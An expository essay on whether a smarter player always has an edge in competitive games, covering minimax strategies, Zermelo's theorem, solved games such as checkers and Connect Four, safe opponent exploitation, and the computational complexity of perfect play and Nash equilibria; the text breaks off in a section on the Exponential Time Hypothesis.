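# Can a smarter player always out-think a weaker one? Limits on the value of intelligence in competitive games

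## What it means to be smarter and to have an edge in a game

A careful child can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent. The game has only 765 essentially different positions, and to avoid losing, a player only needs to complete a row when possible, block the opponent's row, and prevent any move that would threaten two rows at once. Being smarter than that helps only if the opponent makes a mistake. In chess, a strong player beats a beginner in almost every game, however many they play. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper that proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, note that planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

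Does an agent with greater general intelligence always have an edge over a weaker one, or do some contests, like tic-tac-toe, have a ceiling above which more intelligence doesn't help? Part of the answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation, and part from the theory of computation, which studies what computers can work out and how much time and memory they need. Both parts depend on what "smarter" and "edge" mean, and each word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

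### Matching pennies

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies (Nachbar, *Game Theory Basics I*, 2023). Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which one player can outwit another. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) gains 1 and the other (the mismatcher) loses 1. If they differ, the matcher loses 1 and the mismatcher gains 1.

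| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matcher: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so matching pennies is a zero-sum game. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the players have no common interest. Many games are not zero-sum. In Nachbar's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4 each and two who defect get 1 each, so they have a common interest in reaching the better outcome.

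A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. "Always heads" is a pure strategy, one that involves no chance. A player using a mixed strategy chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities, for example by tossing a fair coin. People also do this outside parlour games. Nachbar relays a report that a captain of the submarine USS *Lapon* used dice to randomise the hard turns submarines make to check for a pursuer.

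Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability $p$ and the mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$. The coins match with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Subtracting the probability that they differ gives the matcher's expected payoff per round:

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, works through the two cases. If the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, then $q = 1/2$, the second factor is zero, and the matcher expects to score 0 for every choice of $p$, so thinking longer doesn't help. If the mismatcher favours one side even slightly, the matcher has a single best response, meaning the strategy that scores most against the opponent's strategy. When $q = 0.6$, the best response is to play heads every time, for an expected payoff of 0.2 a round.

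The matcher can protect itself in the same way, since flipping a fair coin makes the first factor zero. Each player can therefore guarantee an expected score of 0 whatever the other does, and 0 is the value of the game. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, a result known as the minimax theorem. A strategy that guarantees a player at least the value is called a minimax strategy. A player exploits an opponent by using a flaw or pattern in the opponent's play to score above the value.

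A player's average payoff has to be compared with the value of the game, because the rules of some games favour one side. Suppose a match on heads moved 2 units to the matcher and every other payoff stayed the same. The value would then be 0.2 in the matcher's favour, so a matcher who averaged 0.2 a round would not have outwitted the opponent. The same average in the ordinary game means that the matcher has found a bias in the opponent's play.

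In a repeated game, the players play the same small game many times and see each result. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) defines the payoff as the average over the rounds, and lets a player's choice in each round depend on all earlier rounds. A strategy can therefore have flaws that are impossible in a single round. For example, suppose a mismatcher plays heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. A matcher who only counts how often each side comes up will find a 50:50 split and conclude that there is nothing to exploit, but one who looks at the order of the moves will soon win every round.

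### Smarter in what way?

The plainest meaning of "smarter" is having more computation or more memory. Hibbard uses it this way in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, where he argues that the better-equipped player wins a contest much like repeated matching pennies. Legg and Hutter describe two simple learning programs that show how memory can help. One keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each observation and action. The other keeps the same statistics but sorts them by what happened in the last two rounds. In an environment that rewards only switching to a different action each time, the second program can learn to switch and the first cannot. A program that remembered a thousand rounds would do no better than the second, because the environment has no further pattern to learn.

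Computer scientists measure computation using the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell along and updates its internal state. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine.

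The running time of a method is the number of steps it takes, as a function of the length $n$ of its input. For a game, $n$ might be the width of the board or the number of past moves. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like $2^n$, doubling with each unit of input length.

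The gap between $n^3$ and $2^n$ is enormous even for modest inputs. At $n = 400$, $n^3$ is 64 million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second or less. $2^{400}$ is a little over $10^{120}$, and Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe can have performed no more than $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. A player whose computer becomes a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as long with the $n^3$ method, but only about ten units longer with the $2^n$ method, such as 50 instead of 40.

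A player can also be smarter about one particular opponent, by having a better model of how that opponent behaves. Building the model sometimes takes computation and sometimes only familiarity with the opponent. In an episode of The Simpsons that Nachbar mentions, Lisa beats her brother Bart at rock-paper-scissors by throwing paper, because she knows he always throws rock. A wrong model can be worse than none. Nachbar works out the payoffs against an opponent who throws rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. Rock and scissors each earn an average of 1/6 of a point per round against this opponent, but paper loses 1/3, so a player who misjudges the opponent and throws paper will lose on average even though the opponent's play has a large and obvious flaw.

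Neither meaning quite captures *general* intelligence, which has to do with how an agent fares across many kinds of task. Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions by psychologists and others and arrived at their own informal one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols stand for the following:

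- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, possibly at random. A game against a fixed opponent is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
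- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A regular pattern has low complexity however long it runs: a very short program can print a trillion zeros.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
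- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments are weighted because $E$ is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

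*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects this last step, the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Different weights could well reverse the ranking of two agents.

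As with any average, a higher total on this measure does not require a higher score in every environment. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue scores very high at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight. Its universal intelligence is therefore lower than that of the simple program that keeps a table of rewards, even though Deep Blue would easily beat that program at chess.

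Matching pennies against a fair coin is also in $E$, once the payoffs are rescaled into rewards between 0 and 1. In this environment, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the same for every agent, including AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that Legg and Hutter prove has the highest $\Upsilon$ of any agent.

### What counts as an edge

Strictly, an edge is an expected score above the value of the game. People also use the word loosely for something weaker, an expected score that is never below the value, and for something stronger, winning every time. A player can have one of these without the others.

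A matching pennies player who tosses a fair coin each round has an expected score of 0 against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. This is only an average, so the player may well still lose ten rounds out of fifteen. Tossing the coin keeps the player from being exploited, but it also gives up any chance of exploiting others, because the expected score is still 0 against someone who plays heads every time.

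Suppose a mismatcher plays heads 60 percent of the time, and the matcher responds by playing heads every round. The matcher has an edge in the strict sense, with about a 97 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. The matcher still loses two rounds in five on average, and has only a 0.6 percent chance of winning ten in a row. Exploiting the lean also means giving up the guarantee that comes with flipping a coin. If the mismatcher notices and switches to tails, a matcher who keeps playing heads loses every round from then on. A cautious player might reasonably prefer the coin, and a smarter player who wants more than the value of the game has to accept some risk or be very sure of their model of the opponent.

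Winning every time requires much more, usually an opponent who blunders or follows a fully predictable pattern. The mismatcher who alternates heads and tails follows such a pattern. A tic-tac-toe player blunders by answering a corner opening with anything but the centre square, which lets the first player force a win. Against opponents who avoid such mistakes, or in settings with surprises, even the best reasoner will sometimes lose.

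Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen notes, any intelligent player has learned to say yes. On the thirteenth, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes, so the intelligent player dies and one who says no because they missed the pattern survives. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because they judge an agent by whether its choices were the most likely to succeed given what it knew.

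## The score a weaker player can guarantee

In many games, a player can guarantee a certain score against every possible opponent. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theorem establishes this for games such as chess, where players take turns and nothing is hidden. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem extends it to games with simultaneous moves, hidden cards and dice. Both theorems hold however much computation, memory or skill the opponent has, so "smarter" can mean having more of any of these.

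### Zermelo's theorem

A child who has memorised a simple rule and moves first will beat a supercomputer at the following game. Two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces four counters loses to correct play, because every move leaves one, two or three for the opponent to take. A player who faces five, six or seven can win by leaving four. Eight is therefore a losing position too, as is every other multiple of four. The first player can win by taking one counter, leaving 20, and then answering one with three, two with two and three with one.

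Backward induction means reasoning from the end of a game towards its start. It works for any game that must end, in which two players take turns and there is no chance or hidden information. The method first marks each final position as a draw or as a win for one of the players. It then marks any position whose possible next positions all have marks. Such a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win for that player, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this step eventually marks the opening position.

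Zermelo's own approach was different. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper and argued that most modern accounts misdescribe it. Zermelo asked whether mathematics could define the value of a chess position without relying on vague ideas like the "perfect player". He called a position winning for White if White can force a win "independently of how black plays". If not, White may still be able to put off defeat forever, which Zermelo counted as a draw. If White can do neither, Black can force a win.

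Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He argued that it never needs more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reaches the same position twice could have made the later move the first time. Dénes König noticed that this assumes the opponent also plays the same way both times. László Kalmár repaired the argument in a paper of 1928–29 and clearly stated what is now called Zermelo's theorem, that every position is either a forced win for one of the players or a draw that both can secure. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) extends the result to every two-player game with alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

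A strategy that forces a draw or a win has an answer to every legal move, and even a smarter opponent can only choose among those moves. If the opening position is a draw, a player who follows the drawing strategy can't lose. If it is a win for one side, a player on that side who knows the winning strategy will win unless they make a mistake, however smart their opponent is.

### The minimax theorem

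Zermelo's result doesn't extend to games with simultaneous moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) uses matching pennies to show that sometimes neither player has a winning strategy, since heads and tails each lose to one of the opponent's choices. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an average result rather than the outcome of a single game.

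Kjeldsen (2001) retraces the argument in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Von Neumann relied on the fact that a strategy is a complete plan. Once both players have picked one, they have nothing left to decide, so even a long game of poker reduces to each player simultaneously choosing one plan from a finite list. He then averaged the payoffs over the deals of the cards or the rolls of the dice, which gives a table of expected payoffs.

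The table below shows the uneven version of matching pennies, in which a match on heads pays 2. Each player has two plans. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the negatives of these numbers.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Von Neumann imagined that the column player knew the row player's choice in advance, which the rules don't allow. The column player would then answer Row 1 with Column 2 and Row 2 with Column 1, and the row player would get −1 either way. A fixed choice of row can therefore guarantee no more than −1. The column player can hold the row player to 1 with a fixed choice of Column 2, which leaves a wide gap between the two scores.

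Mixing closes the gap. Suppose the row player picks Row 1 with probability $p$. Against Column 1, the expected payoff is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

and against Column 2 it is

$$-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$$

As $p$ rises, the payoff against Column 1 goes up and the payoff against Column 2 goes down. The smaller of the two is therefore largest where they are equal:

$$3p - 1 = 1 - 2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{5}$$

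At this point both payoffs are $1/5$. An opponent who mixes the columns, picking Column 1 with probability $q$, only averages two equal numbers:

$$q \cdot \tfrac{1}{5} + (1-q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

So the row player expects exactly 1/5 a round against every possible opponent. In larger games the payoffs against different columns may differ, but checking the columns one at a time is still enough, because once one player's probabilities are fixed, the opponent always has a best response that plays a single column. A lecture from Stanford CS221, a course on artificial intelligence, explains this result.

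The same algebra for the column player gives $q = 2/5$, which holds the row player to an average of 1/5. The value of the game is therefore 1/5. A formula for the row player's expected payoff $h$ shows both guarantees at once:

$$h(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{5} + 5\left(p - \tfrac{2}{5}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{2}{5}\right)$$

If either player uses the probability 2/5, the product is zero and the other player's choice doesn't affect the average score. If the row player tosses a fair coin instead, so that $p = 1/2$, the opponent can bring the row player's average down to 0 by playing Column 2 every time.

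Von Neumann proved that the two guarantees meet in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of plans. In symbols, with $p$ and $q$ now standing for any probabilities over the two players' lists of plans,

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\, h(p,q) \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, h(p,q)$$

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the column player can hold them to. The row player could even announce the 2/5 before the match, and a smarter opponent would gain nothing as long as they couldn't predict the individual draws.

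### Solved games

Both theorems prove that a safe strategy exists, but players still have to find it. Researchers distinguish three grades of solution, which *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) takes from the computer scientist Victor Allis. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the game. In Hex, for example, mathematicians can prove that the first player has a forced win, but nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards. A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures the value from the opening position. A strong solution gives the best play from every position that can legally arise.

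| Game | Result of perfect play | Grade of solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | Draw | Strong |
| Connect Four | First player wins | Strong |
| Checkers | Draw | Weak |
| Heads-up limit hold'em poker | Small average win for the dealer | Weak, to a very close approximation |
| Othello | Draw | Weak |

Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a patient person can work through them all by hand. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to line up four, took more work to solve. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, and needs no more than 41 of the 42 discs that fit in the grid to be played.

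*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a table that lists whether each position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. From a winning position, a player can look up where each available move leads, at most seven positions, and pick one that is lost for the opponent. Each disc fills a cell, so the game must end, and a player who keeps doing this will win.

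Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, far too many to store. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer and compressed them into 237 gigabytes. They also searched roughly $10^{14}$ positions forwards from the start, until the lines of play reached stored positions. They could ignore most positions because a weak solution needs only one good move for the player at each turn, whatever the opponent does. The finished program never loses with either colour, so even Marion Tinsley could have done no better than draw against it. Schaeffer and colleagues call Tinsley the greatest checkers player who ever lived. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and narrowly beat an earlier version of their program in 1992.

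Othello is larger still, with an estimated $10^{28}$ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) used a supercomputer to work out the results of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, chosen so that together they prove the opening position is a draw. Takizawa's program looks up stored results early in the game, then uses Edax, an existing Othello program, to calculate the rest exactly. As in checkers, the program can therefore avoid losing to any opponent.

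In heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so a good strategy has to choose between actions at random, with set probabilities. Bowling and colleagues first published their solution to the game in 2015. Their program played against itself and calculated, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done. It then shifted its probabilities towards the actions that would have done better. After 1,579 passes through the game, which took 68.5 days on a cluster with 4,800 processor cores, the program had produced a strategy named Cepheus.

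Cepheus is a very close approximation. The best possible counter-strategy would win about a thousandth of a big blind (the basic unit of the stakes) per hand from it. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who plays this counter-strategy without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have a one in twenty chance of being behind. The dealer has an advantage of about 0.09 big blinds a hand, but this cancels out over a match because players take turns to deal.

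In all these games, most of the thinking happens before the match starts. Someone had to invent the methods and pay for the computers, but a person who reads moves off Böck's table doesn't need to understand Connect Four. That person beats everyone when moving first but loses when moving second against an opponent with the same table, and extra intelligence would not help.

### The price of safety

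Kjeldsen notes that critics have called the minimax strategy too defensive, because it gives the best result in the worst case and most opponents are not the worst case. Optimal play, like the fair coin in matching pennies, may not exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax strategy is to choose among the three shapes at random, with equal probability. It averages 0 points a round against any opponent. If a weak player instead throws rock 60 percent of the time and paper and scissors 20 percent each, an opponent who always throws paper wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 20 percent, for an average of 0.4 points a round.

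Suppose a tournament has three players and 100 rounds between each pair. One player always uses the minimax strategy, one is weak, and one is a smarter player who works out each opponent's habits. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the smarter player knows those habits from the start. On average, the minimax player ties with both opponents and finishes on 0, while the smarter player ties with the minimax player, takes 40 points from the weak player and wins the tournament. With ten such weak players, the smarter player would expect to finish 400 points ahead of the minimax player, even though the two tie on average when they play each other.

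Always throwing paper gives up the guarantee, just as always playing heads did in matching pennies, but compromises are possible:

| Strategy | Average against the weak player | Average against the worst possible opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-third each | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one-third, paper two-thirds | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the profit with one-third of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a general method with a similar effect. The player assumes that the opponent will follow a predicted pattern with some probability and could otherwise do anything. For some values of that probability, the player gives up only a little profit and becomes much harder to exploit.

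Other researchers try to exploit opponents without giving up any of the guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's errors while still expecting at least the value of the game. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm studied players in repeated games who keep an explicit allowance for risk and adjust it as the match goes on. The 2026 paper's own method tracks how often an opponent makes each move, proposes a response, and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that response before using it.

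The board-game solutions have a similar limitation. If an opponent at checkers makes a losing mistake, the proof by Schaeffer and colleagues may not contain the winning reply, because a proof that the game is a draw doesn't need it. Takizawa's Othello program has the same gap. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes filling it with a solution that covers every position that can arise when one player always makes the best move and the other makes any legal move. For Connect Four, this requires about 1/9,000 as many positions as a strong solution. A program with such a solution takes full advantage of every blunder, but it doesn't set traps for a particular opponent.

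In poker, safe play earns money from weak opponents, because many poor decisions lose money even to a player who isn't trying to exploit them. Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play against Cepheus and sorted those who played at least 500 hands into five groups by skill. Cepheus won an average of 0.225 big blinds a hand from the weakest group and 0.087 from the strongest. A professional typically hopes to win 0.05 from a weaker opponent.

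Cepheus still wins much less from flawed opponents than it could. A perfect exploiter could have won 0.441 big blinds a hand from an earlier program, Hyperborean 2009, but Cepheus won only 0.019, about 4 percent as much. The best programs of that period also beat each other by tiny margins, although some were much more exploitable than others. Their match results were therefore a poor guide to how much a smarter opponent could have won from them.

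### When the guarantee fails

Von Neumann's theorem covers only two players, and adding a third can remove the guarantee. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and if one of them differs from the other two, that person gives each of the others 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages 0. But two of them can secretly agree to toss one coin each round and both show the result. The third player, even if smarter than both, will then differ from them half the time whatever he or she shows, and so lose an average of 1 point a round.

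The players' interests also have to be opposed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who defects is sure of at least 1, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 4 each. A guaranteed minimum for one player also no longer limits the other's score, because one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

A mixed strategy needs real randomness. In the worked game, a row player who repeats the pattern 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 plays the moves in the right proportions but is as predictable as the player who alternated heads and tails. Against an opponent who spots the pattern, the row player loses 1 point every round instead of gaining an average of 1/5.

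The table of payoffs must also include everything the opponent can do. If the column player in the worked game had a third option that gave the row player −2 points on either row, the 2/5 mixture would guarantee no more than −2. The figure for Cepheus likewise assumes that the opponent sees only the cards the rules allow, and it would not hold against someone who could see Cepheus's hand.

Finally, the player must be able to compute the strategy. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, Jeary and Turrini note that programs can only approximate it by solving a simplified version of the game. Their method therefore measures safety relative to the worst score the approximate strategy could get, which may be below the game's true value. Zermelo's theorem shows that in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw, but nobody has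 proved which. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers.

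## How hard perfect play is to compute, and what that limits

Backward induction could solve chess in principle, but chess has far too many positions to work through. A cleverer method might skip most of them, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in checkers. For some games, though, complexity theorists have proved that every method needs a huge amount of work in at least some cases. This limit applies to both weaker and smarter players, where "smarter" means having more computation or a better method.

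### Boards of growing size

A theorem of this kind can't apply to ordinary chess, because ordinary chess has a finite number of positions and a program could in principle store the right move for each and answer at once. Theorists instead study chess on an $n \times n$ board, with more pieces as the board grows, and measure how the time needed to solve a position increases with $n$. Solving a position means deciding whether the player to move can force a win.

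A hardness theorem therefore implies nothing about a board of one particular size. It also covers only methods that give the exact answer for every position, so a program that finds the best move 999 times in 1,000 doesn't count as a solution. Theorists call this worst-case hardness because a method that is fast on nearly all positions still counts as slow if it is very slow on a few.

In Hex, players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. The game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. So the first player has a forced win from the empty board, and proving this requires no computation. It is hard to work out which player can win when the board is already half full.

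A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, however long it takes. Hex qualifies because a game has at most as many moves as the board has cells, and the computer can explore one line of play, back up, and reuse the same memory for the next. A problem is in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the input length and $p(n)$ is some polynomial such as $n^3$.

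The hardest problems in a class are called complete. Hex is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time translation can turn any other PSPACE problem into a Hex position. A fast method for Hex would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. EXPTIME-complete is defined the same way for EXPTIME.

| Game on an $n \times n$ board | Class | Is a polynomial-time method possible? |
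| --- | --- | --- |
| Hex | PSPACE-complete | Nobody has ruled it out |
| Othello | PSPACE-complete | Nobody has ruled it out |
| Chess | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Checkers | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Go, with the Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | No |

Chess, checkers and Go are in the harder class because their games can last much longer. Pieces can move back and forth, so if the rules don't limit the number of moves, a game can last exponentially long in $n$. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result for chess in 1981, and J. M. Robson proved it for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. Robson's proof for Go depends on the Japanese ko rule, which stops players from endlessly recapturing the same stone. Nobody knows the class of Go under Chinese or American rules.

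The "no" entries in the table don't rest on any unproved assumption, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time method. One is to predict whether a program will answer "yes" within $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the combined length of the program and its input. Suppose a polynomial-time predictor were always right. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the predictor to check whether that program would answer "yes" given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. Because the predictor runs in polynomial time, the contrary program finishes within $2^n$ steps if its text is padded to a sufficient length. Given its own text, it answers "yes" exactly when the predictor's answer is "no". The predictor is therefore wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption, so no such predictor exists.

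Because chess is EXPTIME-complete, a computer can translate any such prediction problem into a chess position on a large board, so a fast method for chess would also solve the prediction problem quickly. The same argument doesn't prove that perfect play in Hex or Othello takes more than polynomial time to compute, because nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE does.

On boards of ordinary size, complexity classes are a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. Othello is in an easier class than checkers, but it has far more positions, and researchers solved it 16 years after they solved checkers.

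### A game that no program can play perfectly

All of these methods eventually finish. But in 1957 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a game that one player can always win, although no program can compute a winning strategy, even with unlimited time and memory.

The game uses a fixed program that prints an endless list of whole numbers. The first player names a whole number $i$, the second player names a whole number $j$, and the first player then names a position $k$. The first player wins if the $k$-th number on the list is $i + j$; otherwise the second player wins. A referee can always check the result by running the program until it has printed $k$ numbers.

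If infinitely many numbers never appear on the list, the second player can always win, because for any $i$ there is a $j$ that makes the total a missing number, and the first player then has no winning $k$. Rabin used a list, invented by the logician Emil Post, whose missing numbers no program can reliably find.

We can make such a list by numbering all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and running them side by side, a few steps of each in turn. The first time program number $e$ prints a number greater than $2e$, we add that number to the list. Each program adds at most one number. A number no greater than $2i$ can come only from a program numbered below $i$, so the list contains at most $i$ such numbers. There are $i + 1$ numbers from $i$ to $2i$, so at least one is missing, and the second player always has a winning $j$ between 0 and $i$.

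Now suppose that some program always finds a winning $j$. A second program, numbered $e$, could run it on the openings 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print each total $i + j$. The totals grow without bound, so the second program eventually prints one greater than $2e$, and by Post's rule the first such total goes on the list. A first player who opens with the corresponding $i$ therefore beats the supposedly perfect program.

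More computation still helps in Rabin's game. If the first player opens with 10, the total can be any number from 10 to 20, and at least one of these is safe for the second player. The second player can run the list program for as long as possible, cross off the totals that appear, and choose from the rest. A faster computer lets the second player cross off more bad totals, but the player can't always tell whether any are left. A faster computer also helps the first player, because the chosen total may appear so late in the list that a slower computer would never reach it.

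James Jones published simpler versions of such games in 1982, using a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. By this theorem, for any list of numbers a program can print, there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when a given number is on the list. The players can therefore take turns choosing whole numbers for the variables, with one of them winning if the equation balances, and checking who won takes only addition and multiplication.

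These games need infinitely many possible opening moves. If the first player could only choose numbers up to a million, a table of a million replies would be enough for perfect play, although someone would still have to find the right table. Rabin's result therefore limits general methods, and it doesn't apply to any real contest with a bounded number of moves and choices.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

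In games that aren't zero-sum, theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it is an equilibrium for both players to defect. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize among their strategies.

His proof doesn't include a fast way to find one. Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, compares the task to a puzzle called End of a Line. The puzzle has $2^m$ rooms joined by one-way corridors. One short program gives the room after any given room, and another gives the room before it. Room 0 has a room after it but none before it, so it starts a line. Lines can't merge, and the number of rooms is finite, so the line must end somewhere. The goal is to find any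 room other than room 0 where a line starts or ends. Following the line from room 0 works, but it may take about $2^m$ steps.

PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can translate into the End of a Line puzzle in polynomial time. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for finding one would also solve every End of a Line puzzle quickly. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Rubinstein adds that if a specially designed program can't find an equilibrium, self-interested players are even less likely to reach one on their own.

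Two-player zero-sum games escape this difficulty. In such a game, the row player only has to maximise the worst result over the opponent's columns. For the uneven version of matching pennies, this means choosing $p$ between 0 and 1 to make $v$ as large as possible while keeping

$$3p - 1 \ge v \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 2p \ge v$$

This is a linear program, a problem in which the target and the constraints are built from sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. A larger table adds a variable for each row and a constraint for each column. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and solving a second one gives the column player's half of the equilibrium. In other games, each player's mixture must be a best reply to the other's, which a single linear program can't generally ensure.

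The escape works only when the payoff table is small enough to write down. Each row is a plan for the whole game, and a player who faces 100 separate choices between two moves has $2^{100}$ plans, or about $10^{30}$. Chess is zero-sum, but its table is too large to write down.

When the payoff table is small enough to store, the weaker player can find a safe strategy even in games that aren't zero-sum. The minimum payoff a player can guarantee depends only on that player's own payoffs, so the linear program used for zero-sum games finds it here too. The hardness of computing Nash equilibria instead affects how well either player can work out where play will settle.

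Approximate equilibria are easier to find. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best known polynomial-time guarantee for two players is about 0.31. For any smaller fixed $\varepsilon$, a method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps on an $n \times n$ payoff table. Some approximate equilibrium always uses only about $\log n$ rows and $\log n$ columns, so a computer can try all the combinations of that size. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but much more slowly than $2^n$.

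### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several results about equilibria relied on the assumption that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, which turned out to be false in October 2026. The puzzle has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ greater than 0.

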